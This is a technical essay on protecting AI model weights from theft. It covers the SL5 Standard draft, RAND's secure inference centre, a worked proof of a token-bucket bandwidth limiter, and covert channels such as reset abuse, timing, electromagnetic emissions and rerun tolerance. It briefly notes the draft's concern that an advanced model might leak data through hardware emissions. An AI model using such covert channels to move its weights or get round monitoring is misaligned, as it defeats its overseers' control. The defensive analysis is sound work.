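A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's permission. A trillion weights stored in two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, whereas a 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. An attacker who smuggled the weights out disguised as answers would need more than 300 million answers of that length. The owner can therefore limit how much data leaves, regardless of what it means, and still let out most of the model's useful output. A guard for military messages can't rely on such a limit, because a secret can be as short as the message that hides it.

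In 2024 RAND, an American non-profit research institution, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on weights because they embody a developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing, and because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. It maps 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), requires security that could withstand the most capable states. The institute judges that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5, and two designs published in 2026 aim to meet it.

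### A network inside a network

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the institute, released version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for AI companies close to automating their own research, so it has to cover training and experiments as well as inference (running a trained model to get answers).

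The document is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a widely used US catalogue of security controls. It adds guidance and settings to selected controls without changing their original text. This version covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as those involving buildings and chips, because the Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The design's outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including offices. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The redundant filters in Raise the Bar reportedly serve the same purpose.

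The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, whose machines use the weights for training, fine-tuning, inference or research into the model's internals. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries an approved cryptographic signature, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Research experiments, including those that models design and run themselves, take place on confined machines elsewhere on the network.

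Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but an enclave must still have some connections, since it has to receive new code and answer requests. In cross-domain terms, the enclave is the high side, the rest of the SL5 Network is the low side, and data crosses the boundary in both directions.

### The cap on outbound data

Under SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), companies should limit the rate at which data can leave an enclave and enforce that limit in hardware. They should also monitor traffic and search for hidden data. The rate limit is meant to reduce the loss if those defences fail or an attacker bypasses them.

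A company can stay under the cap by sending less. Suppose a model in the enclave designs an experiment and produces 200 kilobytes of reasoning and a 4-kilobyte plan. Software in the enclave can discard the reasoning and send only the plan, which cuts the transfer to about a fiftieth of its original size. A less capable model outside can then write the code. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave so that their traffic never crosses the boundary, though this puts more software close to the weights.

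The cap works even if the software that trims the output is untrustworthy. Malicious code could hide pieces of the weights in the plans, but the hardware would still limit how fast those pieces left.

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap. They list the thresholds among their open questions and say a company should calibrate them to its model's size and its own threat model, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They don't say how long an acceptable time is, so two companies could both claim to follow the standard with caps that differed a thousandfold.

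The control also depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Other controls are needed where they are not, which might be the case for a small model, or for one that produces video or large sets of training data.

### Secrets that fit under the cap

Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, so people carry the most valuable data by hand, a practice that cross-domain systems were supposed to replace. Encryption makes this safer, provided that the keys stay secret. However, a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so it would pass under any usable cap. An attacker who copied a drive in transit and sent its key out over the capped link would have the weights.

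The cap therefore protects the weights only if other controls protect the keys. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve sensitive operations, particularly those involving weights or the keys that protect them. They suggest enforcing this by splitting knowledge of a key between people or by using software that requires several approvals.

Some of the other assets the standard is supposed to protect are also small, so a cap designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving gives them little protection. They include research that would help a rival build a comparable model, and outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some technical insights.

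Data can also leave without using the network. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might send signals by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware, and no network device could count the data sent through this covert channel. They require shielded racks for enclave machines that process protected models.

### Training across several sites

Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. This seriously restricts a company that wants to train one model in several data centres. In a common training method, each site uses different data to calculate gradients, which show how to adjust the weights. The sites then combine their gradients before the next step. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so it can be as large as the model, and training takes many thousands of steps.

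A courier cannot keep up with that. Thiergart and colleagues say that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules, or may need very different methods. They give one speculative example, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

They have not decided whether to keep the restriction. One of their three main open questions is whether encryption devices, even several in series, can protect a long-distance connection against a state. If they can, a later version might allow fast links between enclaves, but those links would have enough bandwidth to carry the weights out. The weights' safety would then depend on the encryption and on the enclave at the other end, because a bandwidth cap low enough to prevent theft would also prevent the training.

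### Verification in the SL5 Standard

SC-7(10) requires hardware enforcement but not a proof that the hardware works. It also doesn't require two limiters in series, although the standard requires two encryption devices on every link between sites. Evidence that the hardware works would come from exfiltration tests, which NIST's original control requires at intervals the company chooses.

None of the other controls requires a formal proof either. The closest is SI-7(15), which concerns code on AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. A host computer sends work to each accelerator, and an attacker may control the host. Checking the signature on every operation isn't enough, because individually harmless operations can be dangerous in combination. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory into a work area, and another might send its contents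 to the host. If the host ran the first operation on the weights and then the second, it would receive the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies as examples. The accelerator's built-in software could check that operations arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could allow only "fused kernels" that it has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. On an accelerator, a kernel is a small program that the chip runs, and a fused kernel combines several operations into one. "Verified" could mean proved, tested or reviewed. It is also an open question whether the remedies are feasible for ordinary training and inference.

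Formal methods also appear in NIST's discussion of SA-17, a control on how developers document their designs. The discussion refers readers to other standards for information on "formal policy models" and on "formal and informal correspondence", meaning the match between successive descriptions of a system. The Task Force's added guidance concerns the supply chain and does not address formal methods.

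Version 0.1 is a partial draft, so this doesn't show that the Task Force has decided against proofs. The Task Force has also left open who should judge the evidence. For now, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit its buildings, but the Task Force asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower design, for special-purpose SL5 buildings that run trained models but do no training. It recommends these buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The tradeoffs are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

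The design's three main elements are rigorous partitioning of the system, data diodes that make links one-way, and formally verified protocols for communication between "realms". A realm is probably a partition or a group of partitions under one policy. Together, these elements should protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the "inference data", which presumably includes users' questions and the model's answers. The need to protect inference data may explain why RAND relies on controlling where data can go, since a confidential question might be only a few hundred bytes long and a limit on volume would not protect it.

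Inference needs two diodes, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers. The design must also stop weights from leaving through the outgoing diode, and the verified protocols may do this. RAND doesn't mention a bandwidth cap in its summary of the report, though a designer could easily add one to a one-way link.

RAND calls its engineering method "concept-to-circuit". Engineers give each component only the features it needs, design it for that one purpose, and use formal methods on the components that need high assurance. Slides from a March 2026 talk probably describe an earlier stage of the same project, since the constraints match. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, explain how they adapted STPA, a method of finding hazards in complex systems:

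1. They listed the steps of the process and drew a generic architecture.
2. They removed every step and feature that the data centre could do without.
3. They defined how each controller in the system should behave and what constraints it had to obey.
4. They refined the result and repeated the process.

This led them to a custom data centre with fixed software, "no networking", few physical inputs and few people on site. They compare it to a factory. They accepted that it would be slow to respond and sometimes unavailable. Those limits seem hard to reconcile with RAND's recommendation of such centres for emergency response, unless the work is planning that can wait.

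RAND calls for formally verified protocols between realms, but its summary doesn't name the property to be proved. A proof might show that only messages in an approved format cross a boundary, that no message takes a forbidden route, or that an eavesdropper cannot learn an encryption key. These properties protect against different attacks. The protection also depends on whether the proof covers an abstract description of the protocol or the circuit that implements it. The name "concept-to-circuit" suggests the latter, but the summary doesn't specify an unbroken chain of proofs from the description to the circuit.

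### How the designs differ

| | SL5 Standard | Secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Training, fine-tuning, inference and research | Inference |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Direction of flow | Both ways across the enclave boundary, with a cap on outbound data | One-way links through diodes |
| Bulk transfers | Encrypted physical media | Restricted physical inputs |
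| Reliance on proof | None required | Verified protocols between realms, and formal methods for high-assurance components |
| Readiness | Partial draft with open thresholds | Strategy that still needs detailed design and prototypes |

The two designs rely on proof to different degrees largely because their workloads differ. A research company changes its training code constantly, and every change could invalidate a proof about that code. If the software is fixed, engineers can prove it once and avoid the repeated re-verification that seL4 has needed. One component of the SL5 enclave, the rate limiter, should also rarely change, and its job is simpler than that of any of the software around it.

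Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". They don't mention the SL5 Standard, but the criticism applies to it. The Task Force could reply that a company can't do AI research in a building with fixed software. A company might sensibly use both designs, developing a model in SL5 enclaves and serving its most sensitive users from an inference centre.

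Neither design has become an accepted rule. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July 2026 workshop on AI data centre security lists Thiergart's talk on the SL5 overlay in the same session as a RAND standard for Security Level 3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Luis Cosio, one of the SL5 Standard's writers, was to present a separate overlay for secure work areas and electromagnetic emissions.

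### Whether such a centre can be built today

RAND says that secure inference data centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies", then recommends that stakeholders begin detailed design and prototyping. Its summary reports no completed centre or prototype. The claim and the recommendation are consistent if RAND means only that all the component technologies exist. Some of these technologies are much more mature than others.

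Data diodes are the easiest to adopt, since suppliers already sell them. Partitioning is also realistic if each partition has its own machine, as in the first step of Rushby's 1981 design. If partitions share a machine, there are fewer options. seL4's most complete proofs cover only a single 32-bit processor core, which might be enough for a small device at the boundary but not for the servers that run a large model.

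Verified protocols are plausible for simple messages. The filter that Hardin, Slind and colleagues built for a drone has proofs that extend to the binary. A centre with few message formats would need few such filters, though someone would still have to write a specification and proof for each one. Galois says manual verification would be infeasible on the schedule of HighVoltage, the WireGuard project that RAND also funds. RAND's designers can reduce this problem by keeping their protocols much smaller than WireGuard, but they can't assume that proofs about larger protocols will be quick.

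Extending a proof to the circuit of a boundary device has less precedent. Neither Hardin and Slind nor Cliche and colleagues reported such a proof for their hardware filters. AMD proved properties of a chip's actual design, but those proofs concerned arithmetic, not message filtering.

Accelerators may be the weakest part. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products fall short of what SL5 needs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. Manufacturers' threat models also exclude physical attacks. They doubt whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and note that new security features take years to develop. RAND's centre might manage with existing chips, because fixed software, one-way links and a nearly empty building would rule out many attacks. Its security would depend more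 on the building and the few people allowed inside.

RAND's claim is therefore believable for a pilot centre that handles modest traffic and has proofs for a few small boundary devices, but a buyer could not order a finished SL5 centre in 2026. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which covers a much lower standard, says a company should be able to put its 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders in place within six to twelve months. The summary of the inference centre report has no comparable schedule.

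## A bandwidth limiter worked through

The SL5 Standard calls for hardware that caps the data leaving a weight enclave, but it doesn't specify a rate or a circuit. This section works through a simple limiter, designed as an example, to show how much of that job a proof could cover. The limiter uses a token bucket, a common networking mechanism.

### How long a theft would take

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. A link capped at 1 Mbit/s (a million bits per second) therefore needs 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to carry a terabyte of weights. At 10 Mbit/s it needs 9.3 days. In general,

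time = size of the weights ÷ (compression × number of links × rate per link)

where compression is the factor by which a thief can shrink the weights. For instance, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file four times smaller, usually at some cost to the quality of the copy.

| Case, for a terabyte of weights | Time |
|---|---|
| One link at 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| One link at 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
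| One link at 1 Mbit/s, fourfold compression | 23 days |
| Four links at 1 Mbit/s each | 23 days |
| Four links at 1 Mbit/s each, fourfold compression | 5.8 days |
| One link at 1 Mbit/s, half full of ordinary traffic | 185 days |

The last row assumes the thief leaves the ordinary traffic alone. Malicious software in the enclave could replace that traffic with pieces of the weights, so the owner should assume a thief can use the whole cap. To make stealing a terabyte take at least a year, even after fourfold compression, the owner must cap the combined traffic on all links at about 63 kbit/s.

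Whether a company can work under such a cap depends on how much data it has to send out. Language models produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that one GPU, the usual AI accelerator, produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second, and allow two bytes for each. A server with 72 GPUs would then send at most about 1.4 megabytes per second. A link fast enough for that server could carry a terabyte of model weights in eight days.

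A bandwidth cap cannot usefully constrain a large public service, because the service's normal output is too large. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. Services that display an answer as the model writes it can wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which brings the total to 40 gigabytes per second, or a terabyte every 25 seconds. Cutting this to two bytes per token would extend the time to send a terabyte to only 42 minutes.

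A cap therefore suits an enclave that sends out short results, such as the experiment plans in the SL5 Standard. Even 63 kbit/s allows about 4,000 tokens per second.

### The limiter and its bound

*Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) describes a token bucket as a counter that rises at a constant rate up to a fixed capacity. Each message the device forwards lowers the counter by the message's size. Engineers call the counter's units "tokens", but "credit" avoids confusion with a language model's tokens.

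Let c be the present credit in bits, b the capacity, r the refill per tick of the clock, and ℓ the length in bits of the next frame, the unit in which a network sends data. On each tick, the limiter does two things:

1. It sets c to c + r, or to b if c + r is larger than b.
2. If a frame is waiting and ℓ ≤ c, it subtracts ℓ from c and forwards the frame. Otherwise the frame waits.

The limiter may repeat the second step within a tick if every frame passes the same test. It has to store a whole frame before forwarding it because it needs the frame's length. The capacity must be at least as large as the longest frame, or that frame would never be forwarded.

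With b = 10 and r = 2, and a full bucket at the start, three ticks might go as follows.

| Tick | Credit after refill | Waiting frame | Result | Credit left | Total sent | b + r·n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 bits | Sent | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 bits | Waits | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 bits | Sent | 1 | 13 | 16 |

The theorem is that at most b + r·n bits leave in any n ticks. To prove it, let Sₙ be the number of bits sent after n ticks and cₙ the credit left. As with the buffer counters in a kernel, the proof needs a stronger invariant than the property itself:

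Sₙ + cₙ ≤ b + r·n, with 0 ≤ cₙ ≤ b

- At the start, the limiter has sent nothing and its credit is at most b, so the invariant holds for n = 0.
- Suppose it holds after n ticks. The next refill adds at most r to the credit, so the sum is at most b + r·(n + 1). Forwarding a frame moves ℓ from the credit to the total sent, which leaves the sum unchanged. The test ℓ ≤ c keeps the credit from falling below 0, and the refill rule keeps it from rising above b. The invariant therefore holds after n + 1 ticks.

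Since the credit is never negative, Sₙ ≤ b + r·n. This bound holds whichever tick the count starts from, because the credit never exceeds b. An attacker who saves up credit during a quiet period gains at most b bits.

A 1 Mbit/s limiter could have a one-millisecond tick, with r = 1,000 and b = 100,000. In a day it would let out at most 10.8 gigabytes, plus 12.5 kilobytes from the initial credit.

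### What a reset can do

The theorem doesn't cover resets because the two rules don't include them. A designer might well start the bucket full so that traffic can flow as soon as the device is on. Each reset would then allow another b bits, and after k resets the bound would become (k + 1)·b + r·n.

If an attacker could trigger a reset every 10 milliseconds, the limiter would release up to 110,000 bits in each interval, which is 11 Mbit/s. At that rate, a terabyte would take 8.4 days to pass through instead of 93. The proof would still be correct, but its bound would not apply because it assumes the machine never resets.

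A third rule fixes this by making a reset set the credit to 0 and start a full new tick. A reset can then no longer raise Sₙ + cₙ, so the invariant holds after any number of resets. The tick must start over because an attacker could otherwise use resets to make refills come sooner. Someone who can trigger resets can still stop all traffic, but this is safer than a leak.

*Entropy-optimal Generalized Token Bucket Regulator*, by Gore and Karandikar, analyses a token bucket that starts empty, which tightens the bound from the first tick to r·n. *ETM2* (2026) describes a hardware token bucket that limits a program's use of memory. Its counter records use instead of credit, so a refill lowers the counter by one, for example from 2.427 to 1.427. The designers made sure that a refill does not reset the counter to 1.0, which would erase 0.427 units of past use.

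### Checking the circuit

Engineers would write the limiter in a hardware description language such as Verilog. They could then use a model checker, a program that either proves a property holds in every state the design can reach or gives a sequence of inputs that violates the property.

The total sent grows without limit, so no fixed-size register can hold it. The engineers can instead use the model checker to prove facts about a single tick: the credit stays between 0 and b, the bits sent plus the change in credit come to at most r, and a reset leaves the credit at 0. The induction above then extends these facts to a bound on the total sent over any number of ticks.

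This check would catch mistakes that a proof about ordinary numbers misses. A credit of up to 100,000 needs a 17-bit register, which holds values from 0 to 131,071. If a faulty test let a 5-bit frame through when the credit was 4, the subtraction would wrap around and leave a credit of 131,071. The model checker would report the inputs that caused the error.

Model checking slows as the number of states grows. Kurze, Farka and Ertel (2026), in *NoC-Out*, give the example of a network on a chip, which carries messages between the chip's processors. Even a two-by-two network of routers that carries one bit of data at a time has 2³⁶ states. They cite recent work in which model checking such networks took from hours to days and checked a weaker property than they wanted.

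They instead used the theorem prover Rocq to write one proof for networks of every size. The proof shows that each network their tool generates follows its specification and eventually delivers every message, provided that the components at the edge accept messages as they arrive. A compiler with its own correctness proof then translates the design into Verilog.

Most of the effort went into preparation. Kurze and colleagues changed how their design language handles simultaneous access to a register, proved the compiler correct again, and built a logic for reasoning about one component at a time. The proof that messages never block each other forever needed several nested inductions. Automation then handled much of the proof that the design matches the specification, and engineers can change the size of the network without proving anything further. A limiter has a single stream of frames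 and a few counters, so a model checker should be able to verify it without this preparation.

A synthesis tool then turns the Verilog into a netlist, which lists logic gates and the wires between them. Synthesis tools have bugs, and *SynFuzz* (2025) proposes finding them by feeding generated inputs to the netlist. An equivalence checker gives stronger evidence. It pairs each register in the Verilog with one in the netlist, then uses a solver to prove that both registers in each pair always receive the same next value. Like the check of seL4's binary, this removes the need to trust the translation tool.

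Both methods work on real designs. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) lists earlier verifications of network hardware, including a router's address-lookup circuit. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports using a commercial tool, Jasper, to verify a complete small processor from Microsoft. In the standard version of that processor, the team found a bug in the check on whether a program may fetch an instruction from a given part of memory. They still warn against claiming that any such exercise proves a deployed processor absolutely correct.

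### Outside the theorem

Equivalence checking ends at the netlist, and the theorem counts only bits in frames. The owner needs a separate control for each remaining assumption.

| Assumption | Possible failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The fabricated chip matches the netlist | A supplier alters the chip | Two limiters in series from different suppliers |
| The clock runs at the stated speed | A faster clock refills the bucket more often | A sealed internal clock, and an independent meter on the output |
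| The values of b and r stay fixed | Someone raises them through a configuration port | Values built into the circuit, with no port |
| Only the bits in frames carry information | Software signals through the timing or length of frames | Frames of one size, sent on a fixed schedule |
| Only digital signals cross the boundary | Information leaves in light, radio waves or power use | Regeneration of optical signals, shielding and power filters |
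| The limiter is on the only route out | Someone adds another cable or a transmitter | Sealed enclosures and inspections |
| People follow the rules | An insider removes a drive or bypasses the limiter | Guards, searches and approval by two people |

The chip is hard to verify after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. They prefer FPGAs, because an attacker at the factory can't know what circuit the chip will later contain. But an FPGA has to load its circuit from somewhere, so it brings back the configuration port. Two limiters in series avoid relying on one choice, because if either works, information about the weights can't pass faster than its cap.

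Timing and length matter most when frames are short. Gore and Karandikar calculated how much information a sender can convey through a token bucket by choosing each packet's length as well as its contents. With a refill of 3 bits, a capacity of 6 and an empty start, the bucket lets out at most 12 bits in four time slots, but these can convey up to 20.04 bits of information. The theorem's limit on bits is therefore not quite a limit on information. For frames of up to 1,500 bytes, the relative error is far smaller, since choosing among 1,500 lengths adds fewer than 11 bits to a frame that can hold 12,000. Padding every frame to one size and sending frames on a fixed schedule, even when there is no data, removes this channel.

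For the analogue channels, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes combining metal enclosures, power filters, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies risks from AI. The proposal would allow a few kilobits per second to leak. At 5 kbit/s, leaking the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, would take more than three years. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra.

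These estimates come from a three-week literature study, and the proposal still needs a prototype. MIRI's scenario also differs from weight theft. It involves a government that owns the data centre, has agreed to monitoring and loses if an inspector catches it cheating even once, whereas a thief may not mind being discovered after stealing the weights.

The difference affects how much inspections can achieve. If a fraction p of the racks contain hidden hardware that an inspector would recognise, checking n racks at random finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When one rack in ten has such hardware, checking 22 racks finds some about 90 percent of the time. A thief might need only one rack in a thousand, which the same inspection would find about 2 percent of the time. However, the owner of a weight enclave controls the building and what goes into it, while MIRI's inspectors do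 not.

### The Oxford gateway

In a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for a large service that no useful bandwidth cap could protect. It sits on every data link between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes the data that crosses so that an auditor can later demand the original data and rerun the model to check that it gives the same answers. It also overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in the network headers, and holds packets briefly to release them on a fixed schedule.

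Reruns don't match exactly, because the order of calculations on a GPU affects rounding. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide about 0.1 bits per token in that tolerance. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, the hidden channel could carry 40 Mbit/s, enough to leak a terabyte in 2.3 days. That is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the attacker controls every answer. Making the calculations more repeatable would shrink the channel.

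The other channels they estimate are much smaller. On a 100 Gbit/s link with a schedule divided into 10-millisecond windows, varying the number of packets could convey about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. Varying the order of packets from different connections could convey far more, so they would fix both the order and the number. Faking a hardware failure in the middle of an answer could convey about 1,000 bits per day.

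A rate cap and this kind of audit would work well together. At two bytes per token, a 1 Mbit/s link carries 62,500 tokens per second, in which an attacker could hide about 6,250 bits. Sending a terabyte of weights this way would take 40 years. An attacker who didn't hide the weights would still need 93 days, which gives the auditor time to notice. Without a cap, an audit after the fact might discover the theft only when it was over.

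The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python at about 39 Mbit/s, which is thousands of times too slow for their data centre but faster than any of the caps considered above. They point out that other groups have built devices that clean network headers at 100 Gbit/s. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

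### A test of limits inside a cluster

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested bandwidth limits on actual GPUs, in a project that MIRI's governance team supervised. They wanted to know whether an inspector could permit inference but prevent training by limiting the links between servers. Their cluster had two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
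|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with DiLoCo, a method that communicates rarely | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

The alarm threshold was 1 megabyte per second. DiLoCo reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alarm. Under a hard cap at the same rate, those 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transfer, which would slow such a small training run but not prevent it.

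The results support the idea that inference can continue under a tight limit, but the models were small, and the test measured traffic inside a cluster instead of traffic leaving it. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would still leave in under 12 days. Loading a model onto the GPUs also exceeded the threshold, though a limiter on outbound traffic wouldn't interfere with loading. It would block an outgoing backup of the weights, which would have to travel on physical media.

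The test also gives a reason to enforce a limit in hardware. The monitoring software ran on the computers it monitored, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It took a reading every 15 seconds, so traffic timed to fall between readings could escape the rate alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin relied on a second alarm, set at 2 gigabytes per hour, for total volume. A token bucket checks the credit before each frame leaves, so it has no gap between readings.

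Simpler controls of this kind are already in use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes limits on outbound bandwidth in its ASL-3 security measures. They also mention a separate prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit bandwidth for each tray of servers.

### When the device needs a separation kernel

A fixed limiter does not need a separation kernel, because it runs no software. It needs a frame buffer, a few registers and a comparator. Adding a processor and a kernel would enlarge the trusted computing base and require assumptions about caches, boot code and direct memory access that the circuit does not need.

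The owner adds risks by having the same device inspect content, keep logs and accept updates. The inspection program has to parse data that an attacker may have written. The logging program sends records to a management network, which gives data another way out. The update program can replace the others. If all three share memory, an attacker who takes over the inspection program can falsify the logs or send the weights out as log entries.

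A separation kernel can give each program its own partition. The parser can pass approved frames to the limiter and short records to the log, but can't reach the management network or the update program. If the kernel's assumptions hold, a fault in the parser stays in the parser's partition.

Such a device wouldn't need to be fast. Rockwell Collins' Turnstile guard passed 20-kilobyte messages at about 2 Mbit/s. The FPGA link that Cliche and colleagues built reached up to 10 Mbit/s while checking that every message was valid JSON, and the checking slowed it by at most 28 percent.

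The device also shows how a kernel and a circuit can depend on each other. A hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, assigns each machine to a processor core. The circuit that guards the memory identifies each request only by the core that made it. If a fault in the hypervisor put the high side's virtual machine on the low side's core, the circuit would give that machine the low side's permissions.

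The limiter should be a separate circuit and the last device before the outside network. An attacker who defeated the kernel could then bypass the content checks but not the bandwidth cap. Logs should leave through the same limiter, or through another whose rate the owner counts toward the total. The limiter should accept no updates, so changing its rate would mean physically replacing it.

Even the more complicated device may not need the kernel in a data centre, which has far more room than an aircraft or a submarine. Three small computers joined only by the necessary cables would share no cache, and they would cost almost nothing compared with racks at about $4 million each. The kernel is worth its extra assumptions when there are too many parts to give each its own computer, or when the parts have to exchange data faster than separate computers allow.
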